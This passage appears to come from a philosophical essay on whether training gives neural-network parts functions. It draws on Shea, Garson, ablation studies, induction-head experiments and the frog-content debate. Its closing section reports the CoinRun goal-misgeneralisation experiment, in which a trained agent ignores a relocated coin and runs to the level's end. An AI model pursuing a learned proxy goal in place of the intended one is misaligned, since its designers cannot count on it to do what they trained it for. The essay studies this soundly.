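The philosopher Nicholas Shea has such a theory. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Shea counts learning from feedback, alongside natural selection, as a way for a feature to become stabilised, meaning that it persists because of its effects. Producing those effects is its function. For example, a bird that pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste will peck at red pellets more often. The habit lasts because of the food it brings, although it isn't a copy of anything.

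Shea lists the processes that can stabilise a feature, rather than offering a general definition that would exclude cases like Boorse's gas leak. He defends including learning by pointing out that, in nature, both learning and natural selection build complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome. Shea needs these functions to explain why animals succeed at things, because something has to determine which of their outputs count as successes.

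Butlin applies the idea to machine learning and identifies five elements in any process that gives functions in this way. The table lists them for zebra stripes and for a network that labels photographs.

| Element | Natural selection | Training a network |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features can last or change | A population of zebras | The network, with its weights |
| An environment | Grassland with biting flies | A collection of labelled photographs |
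| Inputs | The conditions each generation meets | One photograph |
| Outputs | What the zebras' traits do, such as deterring flies | A probability for each label |
| Feedback that determines which features last | The number of offspring | The correct label, which gives the loss |

Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda".

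A single connection is enough to see how this works. Suppose a unit with activity *h* adds *v* × *h* to a network's score for "dog", and the network gives "dog" a probability of *p*. If the photograph shows a dog, gradient descent changes *v* by

η × (1 − *p*) × *h*,

and if it shows something else, by −η × *p* × *h*. If *h* is zero, nothing happens. If *p* is about 0.5, a photograph of a dog raises *v* by as much as another photograph lowers it. A unit that is equally active for both gains nothing on average, but if 80% of the photographs that activate a unit show dogs, the gains outweigh the losses by four to one. The connection grows because the unit's earlier activity went with dogs.

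*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's account to the pre-training and fine-tuning of language models. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also accepts that training has selected how these models respond, but doubts that predicting missing words gives them functions that concern particular things in the world.

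Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the bolder claim that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss, because training is more likely to retain configurations that reduce errors. The main difference they see from evolution is that mutations are random, while the training program moves weights towards lower loss. They think this difference is irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so set a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

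This reply is too quick, because plain gradient descent has only one configuration at a time and replaces even a good one at the next step. It doesn't try several and discard the worse ones, as talk of retaining configurations suggests. The claim also gives every useful weight the same function. We could likewise say that every organ has the function of helping its owner to reproduce, but this doesn't tell us what hearts do that kidneys don't.

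A consequence etiology isn't enough for a function either, because networks can have a counterpart to the gas leak. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If an unlucky update makes the total negative for every training example, the unit outputs zero for all of them. The slope for each of its incoming weights then becomes zero, so the program stops changing those weights. The unit keeps outputting zero because doing so prevents the program from correcting it. This meets both of Wright's conditions, but preventing correction isn't the unit's function. Shea can exclude this case because no feedback ever favoured the zero output.

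### Selection among brain cells

In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) still requires selection but not copying. Garson holds that a trait's function is whatever it did that helped its bearers out-reproduce or outlast others in the same population, and calls outlasting others differential retention.

The theory grew partly out of a problem about the brain. In people who read English, one region responds especially to words that follow English spelling rules. Neuroscientists tend to think its function is to recognise written words, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the region for this. Millikan could say that the region gets a derived function from whatever mechanism produced it. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, objects that this could be a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating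 or for tracking regularities of any kind, and that it is unclear which.

Garson proposes instead that synapses, the connections between brain cells, undergo selection within a lifetime. The best-known evidence comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on kittens in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80% of cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. When Hubel and Wiesel deprived one eye of stimulation for the first few months of life, most cells came to respond only to the other eye. The deprived eye seems to have lost its connections because the other eye's connections were active, and not just from disuse, since kittens raised in the dark used neither eye but kept largely normal cells in the visual cortex. The two sets of connections may compete for a growth substance that the target cells supply in limited amounts. Extra doses of the substance prevent the cortex from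 dividing into separate areas for each eye, as we would expect if a plentiful supply ends the competition.

Garson contrasts neural selection with neural construction, in which activity strengthens synapses or makes new ones grow where they are needed. Suppose cell A often activates cell C and their connection strengthens, while the connection between cells B and D weakens because B and D are rarely active together. If neither connection affects the other, this isn't selection, and on Garson's theory it produces no new function. Without this restriction, almost anything groups of brain cells do together would count as a function, including epileptic seizures.

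Gradient descent looks more like construction than selection. The program calculates which changes would help and makes them, rather than starting with a surplus of working connections and eliminating the less successful ones. But Garson doesn't require the initial variation to be random, so being directed doesn't by itself disqualify training. Whether training qualifies depends on whether the parts of a network belong to a population.

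### What makes a population?

Garson introduced the population requirement to deal with Kingsbury's beach rocks, whose hardness has no function even though hard rocks last longer than soft ones. Those rocks don't affect one another, but critics soon came up with cases in which rocks do. Neander imagined a pile of rocks by the shore, where waves make the hard rocks grind down the soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in the pile affects only its neighbours, whereas a member of a population affects many others. Peter Schulte then described a rockfall, and Brandon Conley a rock tumbler, in which every rock can hit every other.

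Schulte suggested that the members of a population must compete, so that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. This excludes rocks, because a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one. Garson thinks the condition is nearly right but too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others without competing with them. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defines a population for this purpose as individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of common resources affects the others' ability to use them. This covers helping others to reach the water as well as keeping them away from it.

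Pierrick Bourrat objected that Garson's notion of a population was arbitrary, since biologists also speak of all the wolves in Idaho as a population. Garson replies that whether things affect one another is a fact about the world, unlike a boundary that an investigator chooses to draw on a map. Returning to Millikan's requirement wouldn't avoid all the odd cases, because clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and someone could build a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

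### A cost for useless weights

If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. So a weight's presence in a trained network doesn't show that it ever did anything useful. Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as a constant pull towards zero. Weights that improve performance only weakly end up close to zero, and engineers often remove them.

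The following worked example is original and doesn't come from Frank. If *g* is the slope of the loss for a weight *w*, and λ sets the strength of the decay, then

new *w* = (1 − ηλ) × *w* − η*g*.

For a weight that does nothing, *g* is zero, so only the shrinking remains. With ηλ = 0.001, the weight loses half its size in about 700 steps. After 5,000 steps it keeps

0.999^5000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7% of its original size. A useful weight stops changing when the two terms balance, which happens at

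*w* = −*g*/λ.

The slope for such a weight has the opposite sign to the weight itself, so moving the weight slightly towards zero would raise the loss. Once training has settled, a weight therefore stays away from zero only if a small move towards zero would make the network's predictions worse. This is a good reason to say that the weight is still there because of what it does. Decay also makes networks a little more like animals, in which maintaining a useless organ takes energy.

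The argument applies only to small changes in the weight. Removing the weight entirely could still lower the loss if the slope changes along the way. The argument also assumes that training has run for long enough. If ηλ were 0.00001, a useless weight would keep about 95% of its size after 5,000 steps. And a weight might lower the loss in a way nobody intended, such as by helping the network to memorise one mislabelled photograph.

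The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a proposal on which a trait's function is whatever it is under selection pressure to do now, and this general approach extends to learning. The proposal fits the balanced weight well, because the slope of the loss is the pressure that holds the weight in place. But the weight would then seem to lose its function when training ends and the pressure disappears. A historical theory avoids this result, because the pressure acted on the weight as it reached its final value.

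### Do weights compete?

The weight in this example has no rivals, so it could have a consequence etiology without any selection. Weights in a real network, however, contribute to the same outputs. Suppose two weights have the loss

(1/2) × (*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ − 1)²,

so that a change in *w*₂ has three times the effect of the same change in *w*₁. Let λ be 0.1. If *w*₂ didn't exist, *w*₁ would settle at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With both present, *w*₁ settles at 1/10.1, or about 0.10, and *w*₂ at about 0.30. The more effective weight has reduced the other to roughly a ninth of the size it would otherwise have had.

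This happens because each weight reduces the error, and only the remaining error produces a slope that counteracts the other weight's decay. The error is therefore rather like the growth substance in the kitten's brain. The weights are of the same type, and by drawing on a shared, limited resource they affect how much of one another survives. That seems to meet Garson's definition of a population. Many weights in a network contribute to the same loss, so each can affect many others, not just its neighbours.

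Garson's examples are brain cells and behaviour, so applying the definition to weights is an extrapolation that someone could reasonably reject. Weights don't obviously use an error. The weight that loses also shrinks without disappearing, and if the two weights were equally effective, they would settle at the same size and neither would win. Without weight decay, a weight could keep its value indefinitely after another took over its role. The case for selection is therefore stronger in networks with weight decay, and stronger still if engineers remove the smallest weights.

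Competition is easier to find among a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Garson thinks that if learning reinforces one behaviour over another, the first gains a function, even if the underlying synapses change only by construction. A model's possible answers are alternatives competing for a limited total, because their probabilities must add up to 1. When training makes high-scoring answers more probable, the others become less probable. If courteous answers displaced curt ones because labellers liked them, pleasing labellers is a function of the courtesy on Garson's theory. The model doesn't try out answers this way in pre-training, because the text supplies the correct next word.

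One thing can also acquire conflicting functions from different selection processes. The brain's reward system may have evolved to promote eating and sex, and then acquired the function of promoting drug-taking in someone with an addiction. Garson considers this an interesting consequence of the theory, not an objection to it. A model that learned to imitate people's mistakes in pre-training and then to avoid them in reinforcement learning could be a similar case.

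### Evolutionary search and saved copies

Some methods of training networks have a population in the ordinary sense. In one that Frank describes, a program generates many slightly different settings of the weights, tests and ranks them, and moves its next guess towards the best ones. Engineers use such methods when they can't calculate a slope. The settings vary, they compete for influence on the next round, and later settings inherit from the successful ones, so even someone who thinks selection requires copying could accept that this is selection.

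Engineers who train by gradient descent also often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on a test. This is selection too, but it happens after gradient descent has shaped the candidates, so it can explain only the differences between them. If every checkpoint detects floppy ears, choosing the best one doesn't explain why the network detects them.

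Evolutionary search and gradient descent are closer than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple kind of evolution:

1. Add a small random number, typically of size σ, to every weight in a network.
2. Keep the changed network if its loss is no higher than before. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
3. Repeat.

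They proved that, for very small mutations, the average change in a weight at each step is

−(σ/√(2π)) × *g*/*G*,

where *g* is the slope for that weight and *G* is the steepness of the loss over all the weights together. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed average size. They also tested the result on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. When they averaged the weights from 100 runs of random mutation, they got essentially the same network as gradient descent had produced.

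The match becomes exact only as the mutations become vanishingly small, and it breaks down if they are large. A single evolutionary run also deviates from the path that gradient descent takes. Even so, the result supports Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the difference between random and directed change matters less than it seems, because random change followed by selective retention can lead, on average, to the same place as directed change. The two histories still differ, because the evolutionary program produces worse networks and rejects them, while gradient descent never produces those networks.

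Whitelam and colleagues point out that their method doesn't need a population, since it changes one network at a time. But at each step the method keeps either the old network or its mutant, and a population of two may be enough for selection.

Frank's comparison is more general. It starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide up the change in an average trait:

change in average = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change in trait).

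The covariance in the first term measures how much fitness and the trait vary together, and the E in the second stands for an average. Fitness is relative, with an average of 1. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 1 cm long and half are 3 cm, and the long ones leave three times as many offspring. If all offspring are the same length as their parents, the second term is zero, and the first accounts for the whole rise in average length from 2 cm to 2.5 cm.

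A single network is a population of one, so nothing varies and the covariance is zero. Read literally, the equation puts all the change from gradient descent into the second term, along with other changes in the items themselves. Frank connects selection to gradient descent by letting the population shrink towards a single point. A step size that an engineer chooses then replaces the amount of variation, which determines how far selection can move a population. In both cases, the change is a slope multiplied by a scaling factor.

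This similarity is real, and it helps to explain why ideas can pass between the two fields. However, it can't settle whether gradient descent is selection, because the equation can divide up any change at all, and Frank says that the law isn't an empirical hypothesis. The two processes also differ in that strong selection uses up the variation it works on, after which a population may have to wait for new mutations, while gradient descent can keep going in the same direction as long as there is a slope.

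### Why does this network have this unit?

Sober denies that selection explains why a particular individual has a trait, even when selection has occurred. He compares selection to the admission rule for a class that accepts only children who can read. The rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but it doesn't explain why any one pupil can.

Neander replied that selection does more than this when it acts repeatedly. By making an early version of a trait more common, it increases the number of animals in which the next improvement might appear, so it helps to explain how complex traits arise and not just how they spread. Garson accepts this, but thinks selection still explains only why some animals in the population have the trait. To explain why a particular zebra has stripes, we would have to describe how it inherited its genes and developed. Other philosophers think selection can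 explain an individual's traits if competition in the population is strong enough.

This dispute is easier to settle in the case of gradient descent, because training a network is more like teaching Sam to read than admitting him to the class. The feedback changed the network itself. If the engineers had used different labels, the same network, with the same starting weights, would have ended up with different units, whereas an animal with different ancestors would arguably have been a different animal. Training adjusts one system instead of choosing among many. This made it seem unlike selection, but it is also why the history of training can explain why this network has an ear detector.

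Sober's point does apply to checkpoints. A test may explain why a company released one checkpoint and not another, but it doesn't explain how that checkpoint came to have its units.

### Nobody needs to know what the unit does

A training program resembles Fred, who made more gophers with pointy claws because they sold well, without knowing what the claws did. It changes weights according to the loss and contains no description of ears. The engineers wanted the network to make fewer errors, so its accuracy has a design etiology. They needn't have intended it to contain an ear detector, or known that it has one. If detecting ears reduced the errors and so shaped the unit, the unit has a consequence etiology that involves no intention to detect ears.

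The program does have an advantage over Fred, who could only see which gophers sold. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different. This is as if Fred could work out how many more gophers he would sell if their claws were a little sharper, but still had no idea why. That calculation is enough to make the unit more useful, even if the program can't distinguish detecting floppy ears from detecting the kind of fur that usually grows on them.

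## How can one test whether part of a network is there because of what it does?

Suppose an engineer suspects that training shaped a floppy-ear unit because detecting ears helps the network recognise dogs. The engineer can switch the unit off (ablation) and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. If it does, the unit has a causal-role function in Cummins's sense, but the test can't settle why the unit exists.

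Switching off the ear-detecting unit would do exactly the same damage in a network that got the same weights by chance, where the unit didn't arise because it detects ears. Researchers therefore need evidence about training, preferably from experiments that intervene in it.

The engineer could reply that nobody will ever come across such a chance network, and that if part of a trained network is useful, its usefulness probably explains why it is there. That is a reasonable first guess, but removing a part is often a poor way to tell even how useful it is.

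### Removing a part from a finished network

Language models contain attention heads, which pass information from some tokens in a text to others. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

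*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on three models that had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. With all their induction heads switched off, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

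Removing one head at a time can be misleading. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small network to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. Its second layer had eight heads, many of which became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the network could reach 98% accuracy with only the strongest head active in that layer. The heads could replace one another, so someone who tested them one at a time might have concluded that none mattered.

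Removal can also make a part look more necessary than it is. In the earlier example of two weights that share the work of reducing an error, *w*₁ settled at about 0.10 and *w*₂ at about 0.30. If we delete *w*₂ from the finished network, the loss (leaving out weight decay) jumps from almost nothing to

½ × (0.10 − 1)² ≈ 0.41.

If we train the network without *w*₂ from the start, *w*₁ grows to 0.91 and the loss is only

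½ × (0.91 − 1)² ≈ 0.004.

Deleting *w*₂ does about a hundred times as much harm as never having had it, because *w*₁ had adjusted to its presence.

A part's effects can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a task where a model must avoid a name that has already appeared twice. At one stage models do worse than chance, because some heads already promote the repeated name while the heads that will later suppress it are still weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats a removal test on an induction head as evidence only that the head is necessary at the checkpoint tested.

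### Saphra's charge of creationism

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who explain a network's features by looking only at its final state. Saphra gives the example of a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick, which Europeans once saw as hospitality to an honoured guest. Knowing how cuckoos evolved, we can see that the bird has been tricked. Similarly, a network's feature might be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything useful. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on checkpoints from earlier in training.

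The word "creationism" is unfair to researchers who claim only to describe what a part does now. Saphra accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to some property, don't require knowing how the neuron developed. But her criticism applies to anyone who also claims that training produced the part for that purpose, perhaps inferring this from how well its form suits the purpose. She also concedes that watching training isn't enough to establish a cause. If a part appears just before a new ability, it may have made the ability possible, but something else may have produced both.

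### Changing which parts can form

Catherine Olsson and colleagues tried to answer this question for induction heads in 2022 by changing the design of their networks so that the heads could form more easily. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, single-layer networks then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper networks learned it sooner. This is good evidence that the heads helped produce the ability.

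Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Saphra was one of the researchers. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the relation between a verb and its object. These heads appear suddenly, and soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Chen and colleagues changed what training minimised:

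loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages the specialised heads and a negative λ encourages them. The table shows the averages after 100,000 training steps, with three random starts for each version. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

| Attention to grammatical relations | Prediction loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
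| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging the heads made the model worse at grammar, so they probably help it to learn grammar. They can't be the whole explanation for its grammatical ability, because it still scored 67%, well above chance. Some of the harm may also have nothing to do with grammar, because the penalty discouraged the model from using nearby words that help for other reasons. For example, an adjective can suggest a noun just because the two often occur together. To explain the surprising result in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads compete with another useful strategy, and that a short delay gives the model time to learn it. The advantage from the delay was no longer significant after longer training.

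Similar experiments on image networks concern units that respond mostly to one class of picture. Researchers measure this selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity for its favourite class with its average for the rest:

selectivity = (favourite − rest) / (favourite + rest).

A unit whose activation averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need such units by penalising selectivity during training, with 20 random starts for each setting. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on new pictures from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

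These networks clearly don't need as much selectivity as they normally learn, but the selectivity may still be there because of what it does. A network that cannot use one solution may learn another, as happened with *w*₁ when *w*₂ was absent. Accuracy on new pictures is also the wrong measure, because training changes the weights according to errors on the *training* pictures. Selectivity could have spread by reducing those errors even if it made the network less accurate on new pictures.

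In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, later studied why networks learn selectivity. They trained a larger network for 90 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell, though not to zero. When the researchers penalised selectivity in these layers from the start, the network never fully recovered while the penalty remained. If they waited even one epoch to introduce the penalty, the network did almost as well as one trained without it.

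Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selectivity left in these layers is a vestige of early training. If they are right, the selectivity is like the penguin's wing, and the units may still be useful in some other way. Removing units from the finished network would not show how important selectivity once was.

I find the evidence that selectivity becomes useless stronger than the evidence that it was ever important. Removing selective units from these layers did more harm early in training than later, but removing random units did even more harm at every stage. A strong penalty might also be especially disruptive at the start of training, whatever it penalised. Penalising some other property during the first epoch could test this.

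### Making a part useless

Preventing a part from forming can show that the part was useful during training. Wright's formula also requires that the part is there *because* it was useful. A more direct test is to change training so that the part would no longer help, and see whether it still forms. For the floppy-ear unit, engineers could edit the training pictures so that other animals have floppy ears as often as dogs do. If the same kind of unit still appeared, helping to recognise dogs would not be the reason for it.

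An experiment on induction heads comes close to this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair earlier in the text. For example, if "Harry Potter" had already appeared, predicting "Potter" after the next "Harry" did not reduce the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

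The altered model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 steps, it could continue a repeated string of random tokens 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, for which the researchers excluded equally many tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so training on less text doesn't explain the difference. These results are strong evidence that induction heads normally form because copying from earlier text reduces the loss.

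However, the experiment penalized copying as well as removing its benefit. The researchers excluded from the loss exactly those tokens for which copying would have been right, so copying was wrong on every token that still counted. A model might develop more induction heads if copying made no difference to the loss. The main comparison also used only one random start for each model, although the researchers trained two further pairs.

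Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models need induction heads to learn other things from examples in a prompt. One such task is to continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", which the model can't copy from the prompt. On 34 tasks of this kind, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the altered model did better (22.1% against 15.1%). So these abilities don't seem to depend on a full set of induction heads, though the few weak heads that remained may have been enough. They also found that a common measure of learning from context, how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, mostly reflects copying.

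Researchers can also check whether a part is a by-product of others that form alongside it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small network by 19 numbers, three of which make up its induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still formed and did so slightly sooner.

### "Why" questions about brains

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, propose training networks on different tasks to find out why brains work as they do, since neuroscientists can't rerun evolution with one of its pressures removed. For example, people are surprisingly bad at recognising faces upside down. If networks trained to recognise faces had the same weakness, and networks trained only on other objects did not, that would suggest that people have it because their brains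 became good at recognising faces.

Such a result would show that getting better at a task *can* produce a feature, much as a functional analysis shows that a consequence can maintain a behaviour. It wouldn't show that the feature helps with the task. Being bad at recognising upside-down faces isn't useful, so it is presumably a by-product of being good at recognising upright ones. To claim that a feature exists because it helps with the task, researchers would also have to show that it helps, for instance by preventing it from forming and testing whether the network then does worse.

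Elber-Dorozko raises a more general objection in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. Brains can do many things that neither evolution nor learning separately optimised them to do. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. The radiator produces just as much heat, and both devices warm up when connected to electricity, but the bulb gets hot because of how it produces light. Similarly, people play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

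A task can also be too narrow. Telling zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, but a network trained only to do this could classify anything black and white as a zebra. People also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings, so they probably use a different method.

Elber-Dorozko's main example is a 2014 study by Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise objects and then recorded activity in monkeys' brains. The network's top layer predicted about 48.5% of the variation in the activity of individual cells in a region that supports object recognition, roughly twice as much as other kinds of model. Yamins and colleagues described this region as the product of selection for tasks like the one they had used. But their pictures showed objects against unrelated backgrounds, and Elber-Dorozko thinks the ability to sort such pictures is a side effect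 of the ability to see in natural surroundings.

One reply is that the match with the brain is evidence of a shared history. Elber-Dorozko agrees that it is some evidence, but warns that systems can work quite differently and still produce correlated activity. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard methods from neuroscience on a microprocessor that ran three video games, they found transistors that seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong. Cao and Yamins reply that a hard enough task has few solutions, so any two systems that can do it are probably alike. Elber-Dorozko answers that chess is hard, yet the computer Deep Blue is thought to have played it quite differently from people.

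A better reply is that researchers can compare several tasks, including broad ones. If the scientist with the light bulb had also tried building a device to produce light, she might have found that it also got hot. A brain-like feature that appears after training on one task but not the others is much better evidence than a single match. Elber-Dorozko's point still applies to any feature whose real history involved a task that nobody thought to try.

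### What would count as evidence

Language models raise the same difficulty, because a single loss shapes all their parts during pre-training, and many of their abilities may be side effects. The following evidence would support the claim that a part is there because it does Z:

- Disabling the part, along with any others that could stand in for it, weakens Z more than disabling similar parts at random. This rules out parts that are merely active when the network does Z, and leftovers that no longer do it.
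- The part was already doing Z, and thereby reducing the loss, while training was shaping or maintaining it. This rules out lucky benefits that began only later, like a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses.
- The part doesn't form if researchers change training so that Z no longer reduces the loss, but it does form after an equally large change that leaves Z useful. This rules out by-products, which would have formed anyway, and general damage to training.
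- The part shrinks if Z stops being useful late in training. This rules out leftovers from an earlier stage, but the part will shrink only if something such as weight decay acts on it. Şahin and colleagues changed the loss from the start, so their experiment doesn't show what keeps induction heads in place once they have formed.
- The results hold for several random starts, which makes an accident of one training run unlikely.

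## Which function does a trained feature have when several fit its history?

If nearly all the floppy ears in a network's training pictures have silky fur, a unit that seems to be there because it detects floppy ears might instead be there because it detects silky fur. Engineers could separate the two in new pictures, but the unit formed on pictures where they appeared together, so its history may fit both descriptions equally well. Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of function and usually discuss it using the example of a frog.

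### Flies, food or small dark things?

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In its pond these are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that someone rolls past. The snap depends on a detector in the frog's visual system, which frogs have because it helped earlier frogs to eat. The detector's function could be to detect flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. Responding to the pellet is a mistake if the function is to detect flies or food, but if it is to detect small, dark, moving things, the detector has worked correctly even though the frog gets no food.

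According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor simplified the case by assuming that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Frogs then got the same advantage from snapping at flies as from snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that the history of selection lets us describe the function either way. That is a serious problem for explaining what the detector's signal represents by its function, because what it represents would then depend on our choice of words.

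In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober had already drawn a distinction that helps with part of the problem, between selection *of* things and selection *for* a property. His example is a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, with a different colour for each size. Shelves inside the tube have holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small. If we painted the small balls red, they would still reach the bottom, and a large ball painted green would still get stuck.

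Sober's distinction works even though every small ball in the toy was green, because we know from how the toy operates that width makes a difference and colour doesn't. So it excludes properties that only accompanied the useful one, such as the redness of hearts. It probably also excludes "flies", if that means members of a particular order of insects, because any other insect with the same nutrients would have fed the frog just as well.

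A feature's selection history doesn't determine which of two properties the feature is for detecting if the properties always occurred together and both made a difference. Frogs snapped at things that were small, dark and moving, and survived because those things were food. The frog's detector would not have spread if either property had been missing, so there was selection for responding to both.

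The same difficulty can arise even when the properties don't always occur together. Neander imagined a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin. It took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture. The better pasture made them healthier and so helped them to survive and breed. Every step is part of the reason the new form spread, so we can call any of them its function.

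### Three replies and a hill

Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by moving the tongue. When this arrangement helped earlier frogs, it did so because the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means that there is food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Critics object that this reasoning makes the content of the frog's signal absurdly specific. A frog may die if it eats an infected fly or snaps while a crow is nearby, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of signalling this, because it doesn't respond to anything that carries information about infections or crows.

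Neander applies a similar restriction to food. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On this view, the visual system's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. The visual system can still fail, as when a frog with damage to part of its brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

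Other philosophers doubt that we need a single answer. Daniel Dennett thinks this kind of indeterminacy is harmless, and Karl Bergman has argued that it is acceptable for frogs because it probably doesn't extend to human beliefs. Millikan and Neander disagree less about functions than about meanings. The visual system can be for picking out small, dark, moving things while the tongue's movement is for getting food. The conflict arises when we ask what single thing the signal between them represents.

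Paul Pietroski invented a case where the two answers differ much more. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. Millikan accepts that the state inside a climbing kimu represents a place with fewer snorf, while on Neander's theory it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards it.

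### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with almost exactly this structure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network chose its moves from the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The program generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

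The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so we need a comparison to interpret its score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. One of their pictures shows it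 jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one for which the coin was invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behaviour.

This behaviour fits "head for the wall" as well as "run right". To test which description was correct, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But training had also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic thus assigned high value to being next to the wall, although the same rewards had shaped the component that led the agent past it.

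### What was the running for?

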